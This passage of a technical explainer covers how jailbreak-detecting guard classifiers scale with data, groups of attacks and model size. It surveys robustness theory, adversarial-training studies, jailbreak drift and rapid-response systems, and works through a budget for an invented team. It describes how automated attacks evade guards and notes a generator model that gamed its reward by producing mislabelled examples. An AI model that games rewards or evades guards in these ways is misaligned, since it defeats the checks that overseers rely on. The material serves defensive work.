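Now let the attacker change each number by up to ε. The best attack moves every number against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. After one example the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about εσd. For a fixed ε and a large d, this is much bigger than the signal. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n and the shift to about εσd/√n. (The part of the weights that comes from θ adds at most εd, which is harmless when ε is small.) The signal wins when

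n > ε²σ² = c²ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to constants. For fixed ε, the number grows with √d, while ordinary classification still needs one example.

They also prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every classifier has a robust error close to one half. After so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list z with very small entries, and it can separate the classes only by their estimated centres, z and −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can shift both classes to be centred on zero, which makes them indistinguishable. This attack uses the same shift for every input in a class, so the attacker doesn't need to see the classifier. The bound also covers a test set whose average has moved by that much for any other reason.

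The theorem assumes that the learner has no prior information about θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a method with the right prior information could need fewer examples. A pretrained language model has a lot of prior information about language, so better pretraining might reduce the number of examples needed even where a larger untrained network would not.

The amount of data needed can also depend on the classifier's design. In a second model, every number is +1 or −1 before the attack. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A similar step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

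Schmidt and colleagues also measured learning curves on nested subsets of three image collections, choosing the best model size and training settings at each point. On the largest collection, photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. If the same holds for text, a team that stops collecting attacks when ordinary accuracy levels off may be stopping too early.

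### When smoothness needs more parameters

The second theorem concerns model size. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is small, an attacker can't move the score far with small changes to the input.

Suppose a model with p adjustable numbers learns from n examples of d numbers each, and some of the variation in the labels is random. If the model fits the training examples more closely than this noise should allow, then

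L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level the fit goes. To keep L constant, the model needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the examples without any smoothness.

The proof starts from isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the labels are coin flips, a fixed function with constant L has to take an unusual value on a large share of the inputs to fit them. Each unusual value has a probability of about e^(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n examples is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express, in effect, about e^p different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

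Besides isoperimetry and noisy labels, the theorem assumes that the parameters aren't enormous and that the output changes smoothly with them. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the same rate for certain sequences in which each input depends on the one before. But for arbitrary data in a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only that L is at least roughly √(n/p), without the factor of d. Under that weaker bound, n parameters might be enough.

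Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work on a simple type of network that stays fragile at every size. Bubeck and Sellke note that a builder can also avoid the parameter requirement by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

### Why the theorems are compatible

Schmidt and colleagues ask how many examples a learner of any size needs to be robust on new inputs. In their Gaussian model, a linear classifier with d weights is already good enough, and the same lower bound on examples would apply to a network with a trillion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke take the examples as given and ask how large a model must be to fit them smoothly. They also interpret their result as a bound on how well smooth models generalise, but they call the link to robust error on new inputs an open problem.

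More, Das and colleagues (2026) study that connection in *Does Order Matter*. They show that if a sufficiently smooth model fits its training data below the noise level, its robust error must be higher on new data than on the training data. A model can therefore be large enough to satisfy Bubeck and Sellke's bound and still do badly on new inputs.

Collecting more data can even increase the capacity needed, because nd grows with n. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) present results of both kinds and conclude that robust training takes a lot of data and many parameters.

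Neither theorem gives a number for a language classifier. Both leave out constants that could change the answer greatly, and an attacker's changes to text are not small shifts in a list of numbers. It's also unclear what d should be. For the invented team's 20,000 attacks, an effective dimension of 100 would make nd equal to 2 million. If d instead counted every number in the representation of a 1,000-token message, at 4,096 numbers per token, nd would be about 80 billion. The team's guard model has 4 billion parameters, far more than the first figure and far fewer than the second.

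Bubeck and Sellke faced the same difficulty with MNIST. They guessed that its effective dimension was between 15 and 150, and predicted that a robust model would need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising slowly at 3 million. They describe the comparison between their prediction and this experiment as highly speculative.

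### Scaling adversarial training on images

Researchers have measured these trade-offs most thoroughly on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks with about 36 million to 266 million parameters, varying their size, data and training methods. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew as

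accuracy = 50.86 · compute^0.01

so ten times as much compute would raise 60% to only about 61.4%. Without extra data, the choice of training method made a large difference. Once they added a million synthetic images, the training method mattered less and model size mattered more. This is the kind of interaction that the previous grid of data and model sizes was meant to detect. The results come from single runs, and the team couldn't fully reproduce an earlier record with the same settings (59.9% instead of 63.6%), so small differences between methods are unreliable.

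In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied data and model size together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, at several levels of image quality. Their formula has the same three terms as the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the data term and the floor also depend on image quality.

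Image quality also changed the best way to divide extra compute between model size and dataset size. With the worst images, ten times more compute was best used by making the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. With good images, the factors were about 3.6 and 2.7. A team whose new attacks are poor imitations of real ones could therefore conclude that it needs a larger model, when collecting more data would be worthwhile if the data were better.

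Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 74% of attacked images correctly, 3 points above the previous record. Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90% even with unlimited compute. In a small study, people also did no better than about 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The equivalent in text is an attack reworded so much that it is no longer a harmful request. If it is still labelled harmful, it raises the lowest error rate a classifier can reach, as any wrong label does.

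In a more recent study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 existing image models instead of training new ones. The models had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers measured how often masks, colour changes and other visible alterations made a model misclassify an image. The table shows how much that rate changed with each tenfold increase.

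| Tenfold increase in | Fitted separately | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | −3.16 points | −0.46 points |
| Model parameters | −13.39 points | −12.53 points |

Larger models usually have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so the effect of data estimated in the separate fit includes much of the effect of model size. A team comparing released guard models would have the same problem.

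The joint fit probably understates the value of data, though. It counts images without regard to quality, and the most robust model was trained on only 142 million carefully selected images. Among CLIP-family models with the same architecture, those with more training data were almost always more robust. The study also measured average error on a fixed set of alterations chosen in advance, so the results might differ for attackers who adapt to each model.

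### Scaling adversarial training on text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the invented team's problem. They fine-tuned classifiers from two families of language model, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). The tasks included recognising spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two replies, and each had 20,000 training examples. An automated attack then added a short string to each input and adjusted the string to fool the classifier being tested. The researchers counted only inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

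Larger models were not always more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the attack became more successful as the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On a word-length comparison task, size made no clear difference. Accuracy without an attack would have been a poor predictor of these results, since on spam the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98% and the largest at least 99%.

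Adversarial training helped much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues created 200 new attacks against the current version of the classifier, then trained it on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, or 1,000 new attacks. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds, and so with fewer attacked examples, but they used more compute. A team with expensive red-teamers and cheap computing might therefore prefer the larger model, while a team that can generate attacks automatically might prefer the smaller one. Larger models mostly kept any initial advantage during training but did not extend it.

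These experiments also tested attacks that differed from those in training. Models of all sizes became more robust to a weaker automated attack. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the attacker put the string at the start. Increasing model size seems to compensate for small differences between the training attacks and new ones, but not for large differences.

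Howe and colleagues found that the attacker had the advantage at every size of Pythia model they tested on spam. If the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the effort. Larger models took more effort to attack, so the advantage might eventually pass to the defender if the trend continues. But part of that extra effort is the compute needed to run a larger model, which an outsider sending messages to someone else's service doesn't have to supply.

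Adversarial training also makes it harder to compare models on identical data, as the earlier capacity tests did, because it generates different attacks for each model. The fairest substitute is to use the same number of attacks for every model and give the attacker the same budget against each. Suppose the invented team's red-teamers spend a month finding attacks that get past the 4-billion-parameter model. If the team then tests the 16-billion-parameter model on those attacks, the larger model will probably look better than it is, because the attacks were selected for fooling the smaller one. For a fair comparison, the red-teamers need to make as many attempts against the larger model.

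### Ten months of jailbreaks

Attackers change their methods over time even if they never study a particular classifier. Statisticians call this drift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect jailbreaks using the first month's data, then tested it on the rest. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

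Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, while a version retrained every week with correct labels caught 99.7%. A self-trained version, which labelled each week's prompts itself and learned from those labels as if they were correct, also caught 99.7%. It needed no human labels after the first month.

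It worked less well from a weaker start. The next table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | Starting with one week of labelled data | Starting with one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, self-training | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The model also mattered. At 1% false positives, the fixed Llama detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks, while a detector about a third of its size caught 93.5%. Weekly retraining with correct labels raised these rates to 99.8% and 99.7%, almost closing the gap, but with self-training the smaller detector reached only 94.6%. On this evidence, a larger model helps more when the training data are old or the labels are unreliable. However, most of these figures come from single runs, and the fixed Llama detector's results had an uncertainty of about 2 points, so the exact differences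 are doubtful.

Self-training can't teach a detector about an attack that it confidently labels as benign, and it may reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automatically generated attack missing from their dataset, and the self-trained detector caught only 12% of one and 9% of the other. A separate monitor caught 59% and 40%. It looks for prompts that produced a harmful reply, then checks whether the same wording also gets a language model to answer other harmful questions. On the main dataset, the monitor caught fewer jailbreaks than the detector, so it is more useful for finding new groups of attacks than for replacing the detector.

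The ten months of data may also understate the usual drift. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 templates on one website according to each template's popularity. Much of the change is therefore in how often people used each template, and many later attacks share wording with earlier ones. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

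### Telling drift from a lack of volume

Weekly retraining gives a detector both newer examples and more of them, so the improvement alone doesn't show which helped. The 0.2% miss rate at the start is a better clue, because a detector that catches nearly everything from its own period is unlikely to be short of such examples. Starting with a month of data instead of a week raised the fixed detector's rate by only 1.4 points, well within the uncertainty.

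To separate the two causes properly, a team has to change the date while keeping the volume fixed, and then change the volume while keeping the date fixed. Suppose the invented team has dated its attacks and tests four versions of its guard model on new attacks from two periods:

| Training attacks (invented) | Miss rate on January–March | Miss rate on October |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from January–March | 7% | 18% |
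| 10,000 from January–March | 5% | 17% |
| 5,000 from July–September | 12% | 9% |
| 5,000 from each period | 6% | 8% |

Doubling the number of old attacks lowers the October miss rate by 1 point, which could easily be chance. Replacing the old attacks with the same number of recent ones lowers it by 9 points. The October problem is therefore mostly drift, and buying more attacks in the January style would be a waste. The classifier trained only on recent attacks does worse on the old ones, so the team should keep the old data in case attackers return to them.

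The experiment in the second row is worth running even when drift looks obvious. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, more examples from the old distribution protect a classifier against a small shift because they make its weights less noisy. If the 10,000 old attacks had brought the October miss rate down to 10%, too little data would have been a large part of the problem.

Several things can distort this comparison. Benign traffic changes too, so the team should reset each version's threshold on recent benign messages, or it may mistake a badly placed threshold for drift in the attacks. If copies of an old attack keep circulating, the team should give them all the date of the first one, or the October test will include attacks that the January model has already seen. October's attacks might also be harder, but the 9% in the third row is evidence against this, because a model of the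 same size with the same number of examples can catch most of them.

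## Deciding between more examples, new groups and a larger model

Running every test in the earlier sections could take more compute and staff time than some of the remedies. The hypothetical team should start with the tests that need the least of both, because those may be enough to answer the question and because an undetected wrong label or badly placed threshold would distort every later result.

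### The order of the tests

1. Audit the labels, the inputs and the threshold. Relabel a few hundred misses, mixed with attacks that the classifier caught, and show the labellers only what the classifier reads. Reset the threshold on recent benign traffic. Check for shortcuts with a small classifier that reads only metadata.
2. Train the same classifier with at least five seeds to measure the spread between runs.
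3. Compare the miss rates on familiar and held-out groups. Train a second version on some attacks from the held-out groups, as a control for difficulty.
4. Thin every group, then remove whole groups while keeping the total the same.
5. Change the model and keep the data fixed.

The first step needs almost no training. For the other steps, the unit of compute is one run of the hypothetical 4-billion-parameter guard model on 20,000 attacks, assuming that compute is proportional to model size and to the number of attacks. With five seeds per setting, steps 2 to 4 take about 17 units, and five runs of the 16-billion-parameter model take another 20. The order hardly matters for a linear probe that trains in minutes, and the team can run everything at once.

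A team has a reason to try a larger model early if a released guard model catches most of the attacks that the team's classifier misses, because the input must then contain enough information to recognise them. However, the guard model may do better for reasons other than its size.

### From results to actions

| Pattern of results | Likely limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers reject many of the missed "attacks", or can't find the attack in the classifier's input | Labels or context | Correct the labels or extend the input, then repeat the tests |
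| AUROC is high, and a corrected threshold removes most of the misses | Threshold | Reset it regularly and buy nothing yet |
| Misses on familiar groups keep falling with more examples, and held-out groups are little worse | Volume | Buy more examples, first for the groups with the most misses |
| Held-out groups are much worse, and removing groups hurts far more than thinning them | Coverage | Buy new groups |
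| Thinning and removing groups change little, but a better model misses fewer attacks | Model | Compare designs, pretraining and sizes |
| The classifier misses many of its own training attacks | Labels, settings or model | Check labels and settings before paying for size |
| Removing groups hurts, and a larger model also helps | Coverage and model | Price both remedies, then test them together |
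| At equal volume, old training attacks work well on old tests and badly on recent ones | Drift | Buy recent attacks |
| Neither the data nor the model makes any difference | Context, labels or a saturated test | Return to the audit and build a harder test |
| Results change greatly with the seed or the choice of groups | Unknown | Add seeds and draws before comparing anything |
| The gain is under two standard errors | Unknown | Buy a small batch of each remedy and compare |

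The invented team has the mixed pattern, in which both new groups and a larger model reduce misses on held-out groups. To decide which to buy, the team needs to estimate how much each would reduce misses and what each would cost.

### Estimating the gains

Quadrupling the attacks in each of the 40 groups, from 500 to 2,000, would raise the effective sample size only from 771 to 792. Held-out misses fell by 2 points when the effective size rose from 694 to 771, so a further increase of 21 might reduce them by about half a point. On familiar groups, the fitted learning curve predicts a larger drop in misses, from 4.8% to 3.4%.

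For new groups, the earlier grid gives miss rates of 38% with 10 training groups, 29% with 20 and 22% with 40. The three-point calculation gives a floor of −2.5%, which is impossible, so the team tries two plausible floors instead.

- If the floor is zero, going from 10 groups to 40 multiplied the miss rate by 22/38, or 0.58. Doubling the groups multiplies it by the square root of that, 0.76, and 80 groups would give 16.7%.
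- If the floor is 10%, the excess over the floor fell from 28 points to 12. Doubling the groups multiplies the excess by √(12/28), or 0.65, and 80 groups would give 17.9%.

Both predictions assume that the next 40 groups will be as varied as the first 40. That may be optimistic, since red-teamers tend to use their best ideas first.

In the earlier comparison, the 16-billion-parameter model missed 14% and the 4-billion-parameter model missed 22%. Suppose that on unpublished attacks, which the larger model's pretraining data can't have described, the larger model misses 19% and the smaller one still misses 22%. The team should then plan on a gain of 3 points rather than 8.

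### Prices that reverse the choice

The team expects to pay $1 for each extra example from an existing group and $3,000 for a new group of 500 attacks. Running the larger model would add $10,000 a month. The table covers one year and leaves out the cost of training.

| Remedy (invented) | Misses, familiar groups | Misses, held-out groups | Cost | Cost per held-out point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
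| No change | 4.8% | 22% | none | none |
| 60,000 more examples from the 40 groups | 3.4% | about 21.5% | $60,000 | over $100,000 |
| 40 new groups of 500 | about 4.8% | 16.7% to 17.9% | $120,000 | $23,000 to $29,000 |
| Model four times larger | 4.5% | 19% | $120,000 | $40,000 |

New groups are the cheapest way to reduce misses on unfamiliar attacks. But if most real attacks come from familiar groups, more examples could still be the better purchase. Let u be the share of attacks that come from unfamiliar groups. The overall miss rate is then

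(1 − u) · E_S + u · E_U

where E_S and E_U are the miss rates on familiar and unfamiliar groups. At these prices, more examples lower the overall rate by more per dollar until u reaches roughly 40% to 50%. A service that mostly sees copied jailbreaks may be well below that. Attackers who keep trying until something works will concentrate on whatever gets through, so against them the held-out rate matters more.

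The next table shows when the larger model would become cheaper per point than new groups. Each row changes one assumption, and the ranges come from the two possible floors.

| Assumption (invented) | Value used | The larger model is cheaper when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a new group | $3,000 | above $4,100 to $5,300 |
| Extra running cost per month | $10,000 | below $5,700 to $7,200 |
| Time in service | 12 months | below 7 to 9 months |
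| Held-out gain from the larger model | 3 points | above 4.1 to 5.3 points |

The cost of running a larger model grows with traffic, while the price of an attack dataset doesn't, so a small service has more reason to choose the larger model. Drift can also reverse the choice. If the team had to replace the new groups after six months because they were out of date, the groups would cost $46,000 to $58,000 per point.

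A cascade could also make the larger model much cheaper to run. If the 4-billion-parameter model screened every message and passed the most suspicious 10% to the larger one, the extra cost would be about $1,300 a month. But the larger model would never receive the attacks that the first stage scores as clearly benign, which was a serious problem in the pipeline that Majhi and colleagues tested.

### Buying a small batch first

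All these gains are predictions, so the last check is to buy a little of each remedy and measure what it does.

The team could buy 10 new groups for $30,000. It should first run the current classifier on them. If the classifier misses only about 5% of their examples, the groups are probably old techniques under new names, and the team should look for other suppliers. If the classifier misses around 22%, the team can add the groups to the training set and test on the original held-out groups. The fitted curves predict an improvement of only 1.5 to 1.9 points, so the standard error of 0.95 points with five seeds per version is too large. Using twenty seeds per version reduces it to 0.47 points.

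The team can test the larger model by running it alongside the current one for a week without letting it block anything. This measures its running cost, the delay it adds and its false-positive rate on live traffic.

Another 5,000 attacks spread over all 40 groups should lower misses on familiar groups by about 0.3 points, which is too little to detect with 2,000 test attacks. It's better to quadruple the examples in a few groups with many misses and measure the change on those groups alone.

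Suppose the 10 new groups lower the held-out miss rate to 20.3%. That 1.7-point reduction cost about $17,600 per point, well below the larger model's $40,000. The team therefore buys new groups in batches of 10 and refits the curve after each batch. Each batch will reduce the miss rate by less than the one before, and based on the fitted curves, the fourth batch, from 70 groups to 80, would cost $33,000 to $45,000 per point, about the same as the larger model.

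Before buying that fourth batch, the team should test the larger model again. In the earlier grid of data and model sizes, a larger model helped more when the training set had more groups, so the 3-point gain could have grown. The team should also keep a couple of groups from every batch out of training. Otherwise it will make every decision on the same 10 held-out groups and gradually fit its choices to them.

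### Responding after an attack appears

A team can also wait for a new attack and then update the guard quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach. The researchers gave a guard model one successful example from each of six attack strategies. Another language model made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks, and the researchers fine-tuned the guard on the results and benign prompts. They adjusted the threshold to keep the system's refusal rate the same.

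The success rate of new attacks fell by 99.6% for strategies in the guard's training data and by 93.6% for variants of them that the guard had not seen. In one such variant, the test used a way of encoding text that differed from the two in the training examples.

Peng and colleagues found that about 1.3% of attacks succeeded across both tests after training on all the generated attacks, compared with about 12% after training on a set of the same size made up of copies of the single examples. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest generating model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

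The new attack still has to be noticed. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates this step with a small guard model that flags prompts whose internal representations lie far from its training data. The guard then updates a small part of its weights. Across a series of new attacks, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

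This kind of detector can miss harmful text that looks ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that updates the security company Sangfor's commercial guard model in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. When they tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats, its detector never flagged two of them: false claims about national territory and dangerous safety advice. Their own system also groups unfamiliar traffic by meaning and sends any large cluster to people for review.

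Once staff confirm a threat, Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples, selects some of them and retrains the guard. This takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. From April to June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, probably because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages.

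Speed can be worth as much as accuracy. The number of attacks that succeed before an update is roughly

attempts per day × days until the update × miss rate

If attackers make 100 attempts a day during a 10-day delay, a classifier that misses 22% of invented attacks lets 220 through. Using the larger model, which misses 19%, would reduce this to 190, while halving the delay instead would reduce it to 110. But Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

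Sangfor's results also suggest that adding a new group mostly improves detection of that group. The system added the six threats one at a time, and each new version had an F1 score above 95 out of 100 on the threat just added. Before each of the last five threats was added, training on the earlier ones had raised its score by only 3 to 11 points over the original guard. The invented team's curve could therefore overestimate performance on groups that nobody has collected.

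### Making the new data different

The best place to look for new groups is near the existing ones with the highest held-out error. The team can find these by holding out each group in turn, then ask red-teamers for related techniques. The mix of groups matters as well as their number, and Rolf and colleagues' formula can help divide the budget among groups already in the data.

Input format also matters when choosing which examples to add. When Pham and colleagues left 1,000 multi-turn conversations out of their guard's training data, its score on an unfamiliar set of agent logs fell by 0.1 points. Leaving out 1,994 logs of several agents working together lowered it by 3.3 points, far more than the larger number of examples would explain. The pretrained guard probably handled ordinary conversations well already, so a team gains most from adding examples in the formats its starting model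 handles least well.

New red-teamers may bring new techniques, but the team should check whether they do. It can run the classifier on each person's first 50 attacks and compare the miss rate with the rates on familiar and held-out groups. The collection should include both fixed templates and attacks refined using the target model's replies, as the test set in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) does.

Paying red-teamers for every miss is risky, because the easiest way to produce a miss is to submit something harmless and call it an attack. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) similarly rewarded a language model for writing examples that their classifier got wrong, and it soon began producing examples with the wrong labels. Payment should depend on a second person confirming the label.

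The same problem affects active learning, in which a team uses the classifier's errors and uncertainty to choose which examples to label or keep. For one stage of training, Ilin and colleagues discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable mistakes, then kept the remaining examples that were harder than average.

Training only on hard examples can also harm the classifier. Ming and colleagues ran the current guard eight times on each generated example and counted the example as hard if the guard was ever wrong or unsure. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, after training on different selections.

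| Selection of new examples | Gambling advice | Role-play attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard examples, with more of the easy ones from the label the guard handled worse | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard examples, with more of the easy ones from the label the guard handled better | 98.6 | 98.4 |

The last selection used 2,740 examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play, so it left out a third or more of the new data with no clear loss in performance. Most of the hard examples have the label that the guard gets wrong, and training on them alone can make the guard predict that label too often.

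New attacks also need new benign examples that resemble them. For each new kind of harm, Ming and colleagues generated harmless requests on the same topic, such as questions about preventing gambling. In the image study *SafetyPairs* (2025), adding safe versions of unsafe pictures to a small training set helped small classifiers generalise better. Benign examples that resemble prompt injections also improve generalisation in classifiers that detect those attacks.

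Generating examples with several models should reduce the influence of any one model's typical patterns. Sangfor's system uses three, partly because a single model refuses some requests. Ming and colleagues don't compare using three models with using one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Generated variants shouldn't count as new groups until they pass a test. The variants in *Rapid Response* protected the guard against unseen variants of the same six strategies, but the benchmark had no strategy that was absent from training. The invented team can run such a test with data it already has. It takes 10 real groups of 125 attacks, generates 30 more groups of the same size from them, and trains on all 5,000 attacks. Ten real groups totaling 5,000 attacks gave a held-out miss rate of 38%, and 40 real groups gave 24%. If the synthetic mixture gives 35%, the 30 generated groups provided about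 a fifth of the benefit of 30 real ones. They might still be worth buying if they cost a hundredth as much.

### When nobody can anticipate the attack

A team can only add groups that somebody knows how to produce. If an attack is unlike anything the team's red-teamers or generating models can write, the classifier has to rely mainly on what it learned in pretraining. This is the best argument for a larger model, and it is strongest when one successful attack could be catastrophic, since an update would come too late.

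The experiments of Sharma and colleagues support it, and so do those of Howe and colleagues, except for drastic changes to an attack.

The Sangfor experiments help show which unfamiliar threats a larger model can handle. Ming and colleagues trained several models on the same original data, before and after adding the six threats. Three of the threats disguise familiar harm with classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical notation, and the other three are kinds of harm that the original data didn't cover. The table shows averages of the published F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

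| Guard model | Three new disguises | Three new kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, original data | 71.6 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion, original data | 81.2 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 billion, new threats added | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| 8 billion, new threats added | 98.1 | 99.4 |

With the original data, the larger model was much better at recognising disguises but no better at recognising new kinds of harm. In both cases, adding examples of the threats helped far more than using a larger model, but this is only possible once somebody has found those threats.

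Even the gain on disguised inputs isn't all due to size. On classical Chinese, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 73, but a newer model with 2 billion parameters scored 89. On mathematical notation, however, the newer small model scored 59, while the largest scored 70. Better pretraining may therefore provide some of the same protection without the extra compute needed to run a larger model.

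A larger model can also do worse. Ilin and colleagues compared classifiers with 7 billion and 300 million parameters, and the smaller one had the higher F1 on both datasets (0.79 against 0.74 on one of them). The two came from different model families, and both did very badly on the other dataset, so the training settings may have been the problem.

A larger model wouldn't fix the failure on new kinds of harm, because it can't apply a rule that appears in neither its instructions nor its training data. Whether gambling advice is forbidden, for example, depends on the rules of the service.
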